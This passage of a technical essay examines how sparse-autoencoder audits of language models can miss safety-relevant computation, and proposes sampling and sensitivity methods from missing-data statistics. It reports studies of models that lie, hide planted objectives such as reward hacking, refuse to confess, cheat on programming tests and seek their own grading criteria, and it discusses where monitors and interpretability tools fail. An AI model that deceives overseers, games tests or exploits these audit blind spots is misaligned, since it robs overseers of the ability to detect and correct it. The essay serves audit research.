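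A probe trained on SAE reconstructions instead scored only 0.0018 lower than the original probe on held-out prompts similar to its training data, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. There it ranked roughly one pair in 20 incorrectly, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original probe. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the gap to 0.039.

This is the closest thing to a measured rate of loss for a safety property, and most of the loss occurred on the kind of prompts safety auditors care about. An auditor who checked only familiar prompts would have concluded that the SAE lost almost nothing.

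The lower score doesn't prove that the information is missing from the reconstructions. A probe trained on reconstructions may learn a different direction that transfers badly to new jailbreaks. Training a second probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would help separate these explanations. If that probe also scored lower, the information would probably be missing.

The team also built probes from a few SAE features, which is closer to what auditors do when they monitor selected features. The best single feature did worse than the ordinary probe. Probes with five or more features came close to the ordinary probe but lost more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected them to lose less, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

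Samuel Marks, who led the work on circuits for grammar described earlier, disputed what this second experiment shows. Marks argued that even an SAE that broke activations into understandable features "with nothing missing" might not produce probes that generalise better, because harmful intent could still be a mixture of many concepts. This seems right, but it applies only to the probes built from a few features. Comparing activations with reconstructions doesn't depend on harmful intent having its own feature.

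Peng and colleagues offer a broader explanation for results like these. They argue that SAEs do worse than simpler methods when the concept is specified in advance, and are more useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to specify. In one evaluation they cite, of 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, classifiers built on SAE features did not outperform classifiers built on the model's activations.

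The DeepMind team discovered a flaw in their own data while looking for features that separated harmful from harmless prompts. One feature responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data before running the comparison, and the correction probably helped the ordinary probe too.

Safety audits involve both detecting known risks and finding ones nobody has anticipated. For a risk that auditors can name and collect examples of, these results favour a probe on the full activation. The case for reading features is stronger for unanticipated risks, but audits are hardest to test on those.

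### Lying

The evidence on deception is more mixed. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration and tested them on four other kinds of lie. They compared activations from one layer of Gemma-2-27B with the strengths of 131,072 SAE features at the same layer.

They also trained separate probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half. For these, they first added a follow-up question asking whether the last response was deceptive, with the answer "No" already filled in, and used the activations at the end of that exchange. The AUROC scores were:

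| Kind of lie | Probe trained on other lies: activations | SAE features | Probe trained on the same kind: activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity in a game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

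The first pair of columns provides little evidence about loss, because most of the scores are near or below chance and the SAE had hardly any signal to lose. (A score well below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.) The second pair is better evidence, because the activations contained a usable signal and the SAE features kept nearly all of it.

This fits the DeepMind results, where the SAE also lost very little when the test prompts resembled the training data. The serious loss in that study appeared on unfamiliar prompts. Moustafa and colleagues couldn't have detected a similar loss because even the probes on full activations transferred badly. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which ordinary probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.

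A probe can combine thousands of features, but an auditor usually looks for a few with relevant labels. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as deception are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing team. They gave each model a record of earlier rounds, told it that it was the secret leader, and had other players ask which side it was on. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

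The researchers then used SAEs for a Gemma model to examine some of these lies. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

They also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B by strengthening or weakening features while the model ran. They adjusted more than 100 features with labels related to deception, but none of the changes stopped the model from lying about its team. Suppressing a feature for bananas with the same procedure did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

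An auditor who relied on the deception labels would have missed most of these lies. But the experiment doesn't show whether the dictionary lacked the right feature or the labels were wrong. A feature labelled "deception" may represent the topic of deception, so it might not activate when a player falsely claims to be on the other team without discussing deception.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. This time they ignored the labels and looked at overall patterns of feature activity. These patterns separated the cases where the model made the trade from those where it refused, which suggests that the features held relevant information that the labels did not capture.

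However, the features that differed most had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". They may have reflected the wording and format of a trade and had little to do with dishonesty. The study was small, with 2 to 30 trials of the game per model, and the researchers describe their findings as preliminary.

### Traces of training data

*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tested whether activations reveal that a particular document was used to fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of texts). The researchers split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the reconstruction error, and trained detectors on each part.

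In controlled tests on Pythia models, detectors performed worse on the reconstruction than on the full activation, and they recovered much of the lost signal from the error. The error was more informative than the reconstruction across ten model-SAE pairs from six architecture families. The text's length and wording and the overall size of the vectors did not explain the difference. The pattern disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels, which is evidence that the detectors were not merely overfitting.

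This is the most direct evidence here that a dictionary can leave out more of a specific kind of information than it keeps. Because the result was repeated across ten settings, a single bad dictionary is unlikely to explain it. The result matters in practice if an auditor wants to know whether a model was trained on private or dangerous documents, or if a developer tries to remove the traces of that training by suppressing features.

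An SAE's failure to capture memorisation is weaker evidence about dangerous behaviour. A detector can pick up a trace that the model never uses, and a model that has seen a document may not act on it. Memorisation may also be especially hard for an SAE to capture, because the trace of a single document could be a slight change in many directions, with no recurring concept for the dictionary to learn. A plan or goal that affects many responses might leave a more regular pattern.

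### Misbehaviour traced to features

OpenAI researchers had more success when they started from bad behaviour they could already reproduce. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) studied two models. After they fine-tuned the first to give inaccurate health information, it also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

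For each model, they collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt, 35 pairs for the first and 148 for the second. They then estimated how much each feature had contributed to the bad response:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation on a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g describes how the model's loss on the response would change if the activation changed slightly. A large positive δ means the activation extends unusually far along d and this makes the response more likely. The researchers averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the good response's average from the bad response's, and ranked the features by the difference.

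They needed an estimate because their SAEs typically have two million features, too many to ablate one at a time. The estimate is accurate only if g stays roughly constant between the average activation and the actual one, so they tested the top 100 features by steering, with GPT-5 grading the responses. Steering with many of these features could reduce bad behaviour in the misaligned model or produce it in a normal one.

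The same feature ranked highest for both models. It was active on heated political writing, and the researchers called it "provocative". Strengthening it in normal models increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and unwanted validation by 40%, which were larger increases than any other feature they tested produced.

This method can also recover some of what an SAE discards, because it uses a feature's direction even when the feature is inactive. In the toy dictionary from the first section, feature C stayed below its threshold on the token (0.9, 1.2, 0), but the activation still extends 1.5 along C's direction, so the formula could rank C highly. The method could not find the third number on the other token, because no feature points in that direction.

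Dupre la Tour and Mossing also compared their ranking with an older one, which picks the features whose strength differs most between a misaligned model and a normal one. The older ranking found fewer features that could steer behaviour, and their average effect was smaller. Anthropic used a ranking similar to the older one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, listing the features that changed most during training. A feature could have been important to the model's behaviour on tests without changing enough to appear on the list.

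These results show that readable features can strongly influence misaligned behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour those features explain. Steering with one feature could work even if the model normally relies on several other mechanisms. The researchers also had examples of the bad behaviour, which auditors looking for a hidden problem usually lack.

*CANARY* (2026) reports a similar success with models whose fine-tuning data had been contaminated. Suppressing a small group of SAE features cut the rate of harmful responses from 70% to 10% without reducing the model's ability to predict text. The remaining 10% could come from features the researchers didn't suppress, from the reconstruction error, or from incomplete suppression. As the memorisation study suggests, a model can also stop producing harmful responses while traces of the contaminated data remain in the reconstruction error.

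### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model to test whether auditors can find a problem without being told what it is. In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a reward-hacking objective and not to reveal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. *AuditBench* reports that three found the objective.

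The discarded computation evidently did not make this objective impossible to find. But the experiment involved only one model and four teams, and the teams were not limited to interpretability tools. Marks later noted that searching the training data by meaning had been a good alternative to SAEs in this audit, and he took this as a sign that some tasks need interpretability less than he had expected.

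*AuditBench* repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of human teams. The researchers gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

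The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. Access to SAE features made little difference for any type of model. The best tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

SAEs did help in individual cases. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With one version of this behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without SAEs and in 8 with them, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs.

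The failures had several causes, so the success rates don't measure how often computation was lost. For example, some models cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool showed the investigator a relevant feature, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator failed to interpret it correctly, kept asking general questions about coding, and missed the cheating.

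Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No interpretability tool helped find it, but a tool that made the model write messages as the user exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The SAE tool's prompts are fixed and general. If none of them mentions an Anthropic researcher, the computation behind this behaviour may never have been active while the tool was recording, and even a perfect dictionary would then have missed it.

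Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. *AuditBench* cites evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity, while a problem that developed during ordinary training could be more diffuse. Models trained on documents describing their planted behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it, and audits succeeded an average of 22.2% of the time for the hardest combination of training methods.

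Planting a behaviour could make it harder to find in one respect. The SAE in this benchmark was built for the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B, so it could not have learned a concept that fine-tuning added later. In the experiment with the fictional dessert brand, the planted concept ended up in the reconstruction error for this kind of reason. An auditor could avoid this problem by training a new SAE on the final model, although the new SAE could still miss a rare concept.

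### Findings in system cards

Developers' own audits are the main source of evidence about behaviour that nobody planted. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature exposed Claude Mythos Preview's search for its own grading criteria. This success is important because the behaviour arose in training and the company was preparing to use the model.

The finding is also a selected success, because a system card can describe the problems an audit found but not the ones it missed. It therefore doesn't tell us what share of concerning episodes the features caught. Searching for files also leaves a record in the transcript, so a monitor that only read the text might have flagged the same episode. Running both methods on the same transcripts would show what each one adds, including some episodes the other missed.

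### Whether loss rises with safety relevance

A literature search found no study that directly measures whether SAEs are more likely to lose computation that matters for safety than other computation. The failures above show that SAEs can lose safety-relevant computation. To show that SAEs lose it more often, researchers would also need to know how often they lose ordinary computation under the same conditions.

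The DeepMind comparison comes closest to a direct measurement, but it covers only harmful intent. Its loss of 0.048 would be worrying if probes for ordinary topics lost almost nothing on equally unfamiliar prompts. If those probes lost just as much, the unfamiliar prompts would explain the loss, with no separate effect from safety relevance. The memorisation study likewise compares two parts of the activation for only one property, without testing a comparable property unrelated to safety.

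The missing refusal feature and the disguised malware request are the better-understood failures so far, and they probably come from rare training examples and unusual inputs. In Rubin's terms, these losses could be "missing at random" once an auditor accounts for both causes. Safety audits would still miss more than other audits because they encounter both causes more often.

Researchers could directly test whether SAEs lose more information about safety concepts than about other concepts. They could choose a few dozen safety concepts and match each with an ordinary concept that is equally common in the SAE's training data. For each concept, they would train one probe on the model's activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions, then compare the probes' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar texts. If switching to reconstructions reduced accuracy more for safety concepts than for their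 matches on the same kind of text, rarity and unfamiliarity could not explain the whole loss. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several SAEs, and it would still cover only concepts that they can name and collect examples of.

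## Checking a sample of the discarded part

When people don't answer a survey, researchers can try harder to reach a random sample of them, for instance by sending an interviewer instead of another letter. The answers show roughly how non-respondents differ from respondents. An auditor can likewise take a closer look at a random sample of the discarded part of a model's activity, because the feature strengths and the reconstruction error are still available. The sample won't reveal everything the first pass missed, but the auditor can use it to estimate an upper limit on how much was missed.

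### Drawing the sample

The auditor starts by listing everything the audit dropped and why: features nobody could label, features a filter removed, and nodes pruned from graphs. For reconstruction error, the auditor makes a separate list of token positions. The auditor can pick conversations at random and then a few tokens from each, to avoid drawing hundreds of similar tokens from a few long transcripts.

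The next step is to divide the list by estimated influence on the output and by type of prompt. Suppose the list contains 5,000 discarded features, and 500 of them are active mainly on suspicious transcripts, such as staged temptations. A plain random sample of 300 would include only about 30 of those 500. The auditor could instead sample 150 from the 500 and 150 from the other 4,500, then weight the results so that each feature sampled from the larger group counts as 30 and each from the smaller group as about three.

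Auditors have to choose features at random within each group. They can also read the features that look most interesting, but those are poor evidence about the rest.

The second examination also has to be more thorough than the first, or it will fail on the same features. Examiners could read a hundred examples from across the feature's range of activation strengths, including some from the transcripts under investigation, instead of a label and a few of the strongest examples. Two people should judge each feature independently before seeing its automatic label, which might sway them.

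Overseers should also test what each sampled feature does. Removing a feature (ablation) can make it look less important than it is. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a model can adopt, explains that other features may still carry part of the same concept, or the model may recover the information from another token. The researchers instead steered with each feature in both directions. But steering pushes activations outside their normal range, so it may show what a feature can do rather than what it usually does.

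Small effects from single features aren't reassuring either. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) looked for features that affect calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Ablating 300 selected features one at a time changed the calibration error by an average of 0.0125 percentage points, while a method that used the full activations reduced it by more than 15 points. Steering with 50 to 300 of the features together didn't help, so those features probably didn't capture the useful information.

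### What the sample can rule out

Suppose the examiners find nothing relevant to safety among 300 features drawn at random from 5,000. If 50 of the 5,000 were relevant, each would have had a 94% chance of falling outside the sample. The chance that all 50 did so is about

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

or 4.5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 50 of the dropped features, or 1%, are relevant. A quick approximation for a long list is 3 divided by the number examined, here 3/300.

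This limit assumes that examiners recognise every relevant feature they see. If they recognise only half, each relevant feature has a 3% chance of being in the sample and recognised, and the limit doubles to about 100. Auditors can estimate the recognition rate by mixing known relevant features into the sample. The estimate will probably be too high, because someone has already managed to interpret those features. Sampled features that remain unreadable don't count as negative results, so the auditor has to state an assumption about them.

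If the divided sample turned up no relevant features, the upper limit on their number in the group of 500 would be about 8, compared with about 46 under the plain random sample, but the limit for the other 4,500 would rise from about 48 to 87. Each limit holds with 95% confidence on its own, but the confidence that both hold may be lower.

Sampling is much worse at catching a handful of features. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one relevant feature, examiners would need to read this many of the 5,000:

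| Relevant features among the 5,000 | Features to examine |
|---|---|
| 50 | 290 |
| 20 | 690 |
| 10 | 1,290 |
| 5 | 2,250 |
| 2 | 3,880 |
| 1 | 4,750 |

If only one discarded feature is relevant, the chance that a random sample includes it equals the share of features examined, so a 95% chance of finding it requires examining 95% of them. If a single mechanism could do serious harm, the auditor needs a way to search for it by its effects or its subject.

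But even a small sample is informative if it contains relevant features. Two among the 300 would suggest about 33 in the 5,000, with an upper limit of around 100. In the invented dictionary from earlier, 20 of the 1,000 dropped features were relevant. A random sample of 150 dropped features would contain three relevant ones on average, with a 96% chance of at least one, so an extra afternoon or two of reading would probably have exposed that audit's bias.

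### Patching random groups of components

Auditors can also look for discarded components with large effects, without interpreting them. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's activation with the value it has on a contrasting prompt, then measure the change in the output. This takes a separate run of the model for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model.

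Attribution patching is a common shortcut that estimates the effect of every component from two forward runs and one backward run. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. The estimate can be far too small when an attention weight is close to its maximum, because a small change barely moves the weight and the slope is near zero, even though the full replacement might move it a lot. It can also be far too small when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers.

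Kramár and colleagues adjusted the method for both problems and called the result AtP*. Since it could still miss important components, they added a diagnostic that limits the size of any effect it missed. They set aside the 1,024 components with the largest estimates, which an auditor can check one by one, and patched random subsets of the remainder. For a component n, they then calculated

effect of n ≈ (average effect of subsets with n) − (average effect of subsets without n)

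If patching subsets that include component n changes the output by 0.5 on average, and patching subsets without it changes the output by 0.2, the effect of n is about 0.3. Every run provides information about every component, so this takes far fewer runs than patching each component individually. A statistical test then gives an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any remaining component. In one example, the diagnostic found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, AtP* had missed no large effects, and the bound kept falling as the researchers tested more subsets.

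Unlike a sample of features, this diagnostic covers every component on the list, including those nobody can interpret. The list could also include dropped features and error nodes, but Kramár and colleagues tested only neurons and parts of attention heads, in models with up to 12 billion parameters.

The calculation assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up. This fails if two components can compensate for each other, because patching either one alone then changes little. The threshold also applies to each component separately, so many small effects could still matter together. As with pruning, averaging over many prompts can hide rare effects. For example, Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to a particular name. An auditor should therefore run the test on the suspicious transcripts themselves and measure something close to the behaviour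 in question, such as the probability of a refusal.

### Better estimates of what was missed

Later work has improved the estimates that decide which components an auditor checks. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error in attribution patching to the way the rest of the network responds to a change. AtP* corrects mainly for what happens right next to the component. They propose a reliability score,

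R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

where δ is the change in the activation, Δ̂ is the attribution estimate, and H describes how the slope itself changes as the activation moves. When R is close to 1, the curvature could be as large as the estimate.

One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but only 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the suggested cutoff of 0.3, so an auditor using the score would have known to check it. But the cutoff is not very selective. In Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% of all components to catch 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half.

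Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to correct the estimates. The correction cut the error for the five most important components from 20% to 4% on a name-tracking task in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 61% to 57% on recalling facts in Gemma-2-9B. An auditor may find the reliability score more useful than the correction, since it could be used to divide up a follow-up sample.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) comes closest to a survey follow-up. The researchers sorted a layer's neurons by estimated influence, divided them into eight equal groups, and measured the exact effects of a small random sample from each. They then shifted the estimates for all the unmeasured neurons by the sample's median error, and used the rest of their 256 measurements to check the largest estimates.

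On three simple language tasks in Gemma-2-9B, shifting the estimates by the median error of a representative sample left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons were enough to get most of this improvement. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. This is direct evidence against judging the discarded part by its most prominent members, although the experiment used neurons, not SAE features.

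*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proof instead of sampling. For a chosen circuit, its method checks every value that the components outside the circuit could take on inputs within a set distance of a starting input. If none of those values changes the output by more than a fixed tolerance, the discarded components cannot matter much for any input in that range. This is a far stronger guarantee than a sample gives, but the range has to be continuous, which suits images better than text. A disguised request would probably fall outside any range small enough to check.

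### Training a second dictionary on the error

Reconstruction error is harder to sample usefully, because a single error vector comes with no label and no other examples of the same thing. A second SAE can supply both by looking for directions that recur in the error, as in the experiment that recovered a planted dessert brand. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, kept a general SAE fixed and trained a small second one to predict its error on specialised text. The second SAE had 1,024 features, with about five active on each token. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of variance explained rose as follows:

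| Text | General SAE | Both SAEs | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% |

Adding the second SAE changed results on general text by less than 1%. Retraining the whole SAE on UN debates explained more of the variance there (0.850), but reduced the variance explained on general text from 0.719 to 0.515. An auditor can also keep the first dictionary's labels when a second SAE is added, because the first dictionary doesn't change. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that adding the outputs of several SAEs is equivalent to joining their features into one dictionary, so the auditor has one longer list to label and sample.

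Koriagin and colleagues used a billion tokens of text for each subject, and nobody has that much text showing models deceiving their overseers. Even with a billion tokens, 28% of the variance on chemistry text remained unexplained.

A second SAE can also miss concepts that aren't left in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out which concepts an ideal dictionary can leave there. A concept can stay in the error if it varies widely while the existing features are inactive. But if "labrador" is present only when "dog" is, the dictionary has to mix the labrador direction into its dog feature, which leaves little for a second SAE to find. For the same reason, a second SAE could miss a form of deception that appears only alongside some broader concept, such as negotiation.

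### Larger and specialised dictionaries

A larger dictionary recovers some of the missing features without anyone having to name a subject first, but the returns diminish. O'Neill and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The researchers also found that error falls as the dictionary grows but levels off above zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the reason is unresolved.

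Engels and colleagues used the outputs of SAEs on earlier layers to predict part of the error in a later layer. This reduced the nonlinear error by more than a better search for feature combinations did. The method may take relatively little work for auditors who already have those SAEs, and it could help them trace some of the unexplained activity back to labeled features.

A specialised dictionary needs much less data than a general one if the auditor can name the subject. Muhamed and colleagues used 9,200 tokens of physics text to retrieve 13.9 million similar tokens from a web corpus. Adapting an existing SAE to that text took less than 12 hours on four GPUs. They got similar results with toxic language, so a small set of worrying transcripts might be enough to start a dictionary for another safety concern.

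However, the retrieved text has to resemble what the model does, and a model's own attempts to mislead an overseer may not resemble anything on the web. Training repeatedly on the starting examples improved results on similar text but worsened them on text about the same subject in another format. The medical dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues trained also left a more nonlinear error, so another dictionary of the same kind would probably recover less from it.

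Fine-tuning the language model to make better predictions from the SAE's reconstructions can improve the scores, but it is unsuitable for audits. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) used this method in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leaving the SAE unchanged. It closed 30% to 55% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. But an auditor would then be examining a different model from the one the developer plans to release. The fine-tuned model may have learned to predict well without a concept that the SAE lost, in which case the score would improve but the auditor could read nothing new.

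### Probes on the full activation

A probe trained on the full activation doesn't depend on a dictionary, because the activation contains both the reconstruction and the error. It is a good way to check a specific claim, such as that no deception feature was active. The auditor can repeat the comparison researchers made for harmful intent, training one probe on the activations x and another on the reconstructions x̂. If only the probe on x works on unfamiliar prompts, the lack of active features for a concept is weak evidence that the concept was absent. A third probe, trained on the error ε, can test whether the error contains the missing information.

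Training a probe takes little computing power but requires labelled examples, so a probe can't find risks that nobody has anticipated and may miss kinds of deception unlike those in its examples. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, the auditor has to change the activation along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Decomposing the weights instead

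A model's weights are the fixed numbers that determine how it transforms its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any input. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is.

Braun and colleagues use a stricter test for unnecessary pieces than most work on circuits does. They require the output to be preserved when these pieces are fully or partly removed, in any combination. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing just one changes it. A test that removes everything outside the circuit at once would therefore count both as irrelevant. During training, Braun and colleagues search for the combinations that change the output most. This should make it less likely that computation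 is hidden in parts the decomposition treats as unimportant, although a search can miss the worst combination.

The method also recovers computations spread over several attention heads, which attribution graphs with fixed attention patterns leave out. At the same sparsity, it reproduced the model's behaviour better than transcoders with standard training, and its pieces were about as interpretable as theirs.

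This method also leaves a remainder, because the pieces don't add up exactly to the original weights. Braun and colleagues store the remainder in extra components, which they train to be small. As with error nodes, the total then matches by construction, so an auditor would need to test what those components do. People or labelling models still have to interpret the pieces. The method's largest demonstration so far is on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, far smaller than the models that developers audit before release.

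## Sensitivity analysis: how much hidden computation would change the conclusion

Auditors who have read only a sample of the discarded part can work out how much hidden computation the rest would have to contain to overturn their conclusion, then judge whether that much is plausible. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) recommends requiring it in trial reports, because the data can never rule out that outcomes are missing not at random.

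### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious method assumes nothing about the missing part. According to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, it grew out of work that the economist Charles Manski began in 1989. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, starts from the fact that an overall average is a weighted mix of the averages for observed and missing cases. If the quantity can't fall below g₀ or rise above g₁, the overall average must lie between

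P(observed) × E[g | observed] + P(missing) × g₀

and

P(observed) × E[g | observed] + P(missing) × g₁

For a share, g₀ is 0 and g₁ is 1, so the range is as wide as the missing proportion. If 20% of people don't answer a survey and 60% of the others support a policy, true support is between 48% and 68%. Surveying more people doesn't narrow the range unless a larger proportion of them answer.

These bounds also apply to an attribution graph. Suppose an auditor traces 70% of the influence on a model's answer to features they have read. Benign features, such as those for the subject of the question, account for 45 percentage points, and suspicious ones for 25. The other 30 points come from error nodes and unread features. The benign share of the total is then between 45%, if none of the untraced influence is benign, and 75%, if all of it is.

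The auditor wants to report that the answer is mostly benign, meaning that at least half of the influence on it is benign. This requires at least 5 of the 30 untraced points, or one sixth, to be benign. Because 64% of the traced influence is benign, the untraced influence would have to be very different to overturn the conclusion.

However, these percentages ignore the direction of influence, because coverage scores for attribution graphs use absolute values. Suppose 25 of the 45 benign points push the model towards its answer and 20 push against it, while all 25 suspicious points push towards it. The benign features then account for most of the traced influence, but their net effect on the answer is only 5, compared with 25 for the suspicious features. The untraced part could add anything from −30 to +30. An auditor should therefore calculate bounds for the net effect as well as for the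 share.

The bounds also assume that the auditor's labels are correct. If a tenth of the influence labeled benign is really suspicious, only 40.5 points are benign, and the conclusion requires 32% of the untraced influence to be benign instead of 17%. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) raises a more basic concern, that a sparse replacement such as a transcoder may reach the same output as the model by a different mechanism. If so, even the traced 70% may misdescribe the model, whatever we assume about the other 30%.

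Worst-case bounds are much less useful for rare features. In the invented dictionary from earlier, the auditor interpreted 9,000 features, found 9 relevant to safety, and dropped another 1,000. With no further assumptions, the dictionary could contain anywhere from 9 to 1,009 relevant features. Jiang and Ding (2018) note in *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* that such bounds are often too wide to be informative. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but make the result less believable, a trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

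A modest assumption can still help a lot. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that some outcomes are missing for reasons connected with the outcome and others for harmless reasons, such as a patient moving house. In its hypothetical example, a treatment raises the risk of an illness by 17 percentage points, and 21% of outcomes are missing. The worst-case range for the effect runs from −7 to +35 points, so it doesn't show whether the treatment is harmful.

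Their formulas give a narrower range, from just below 0 to 28 points, if the researchers know that only two-thirds of the missing outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcome. If they can also assume that those patients had at least as high a risk as similar patients with recorded outcomes, the range is 4 to 26 points, which is enough to show harm.

An auditor could treat untraced influence in the same way. Some of it may be missing only because the pruning threshold was arbitrary. If half of the 30 untraced points are missing for this reason and resemble the traced influence, they add about 9.6 benign points, which brings the benign share to at least 54.6% even if the other half is entirely suspicious. The auditor still has to justify the assumption about the first half, for example by reading a random sample of the pruned nodes.

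### Shift parameters and tipping points

Researchers can also assume that the missing cases differ from the observed ones by a specific amount, and then vary that amount. This approach uses a pattern-mixture model. As Little (1993), in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data*, explains, such a model describes observed and missing cases separately, whereas a selection model describes how the chance of being missing depends on the values. The National Research Council gives the simplest version:

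μ = πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₀, with μ₀ = μ₁ + Δ

Here π is the proportion observed, μ₁ is the average among observed cases, and μ₀ is the average among missing ones. The shift parameter Δ is the difference between the two averages. In this simple case, Δ = 0 means the data are missing at random. The data contain no information about Δ, so the analyst repeats the calculation for a range of values.

*Nonignorable missing data*, a textbook chapter, shows how to judge what difference between missing and observed values is reasonable to assume. In its example, the chance that a study records someone's blood pressure rises from 65% for the lowest readings to 100% for the highest. Even with this fairly extreme pattern, the missing readings average only 13 mmHg below the observed ones. A shift of −5 or −10 mmHg is therefore plausible, while −20 would require nearly all the missing readings to be among the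 very lowest. Because 12% of readings are missing, a 13 mmHg shift changes the overall average by only 1.6 mmHg.

For shares, the National Research Council suggests applying the shift to the odds, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the attribution graph, the odds that traced influence is benign are 45 to 25, or 1.8. Different assumptions about the untraced part give these results:

| Odds that untraced influence is benign | Benign share of untraced influence | Benign share overall |
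|---|---|---|
| Same as for traced influence | 64% | 64% |
| 3 times lower | 38% | 56% |
| 9 times lower | 17% | 50% |
| 27 times lower | 6% | 47% |

The tipping point is the mildest assumption that overturns the conclusion, which here is that the odds are just over nine times lower. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* describes the same procedure in two drug trials, where researchers add penalties to the estimated values for missing patients until the main conclusion changes.

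A similar calculation works for the search for relevant features. Let π be the proportion of features the auditor interpreted, and ρ the rate of relevant features among the dropped ones divided by the rate among the interpreted ones. The share of relevant features that the audit caught is

π / (π + (1 − π)ρ)

With 90% of features interpreted, the audit catches at least half of the relevant ones as long as ρ is no more than 9. In the invented dictionary, ρ was 20 (2% against 0.1%), and the audit caught only 31%. The largest ρ at which the audit still catches half would rise to 99 if 99% of features were interpreted, and fall to 2.3 if only 70% were. This formula covers only concepts that have a feature in the dictionary.

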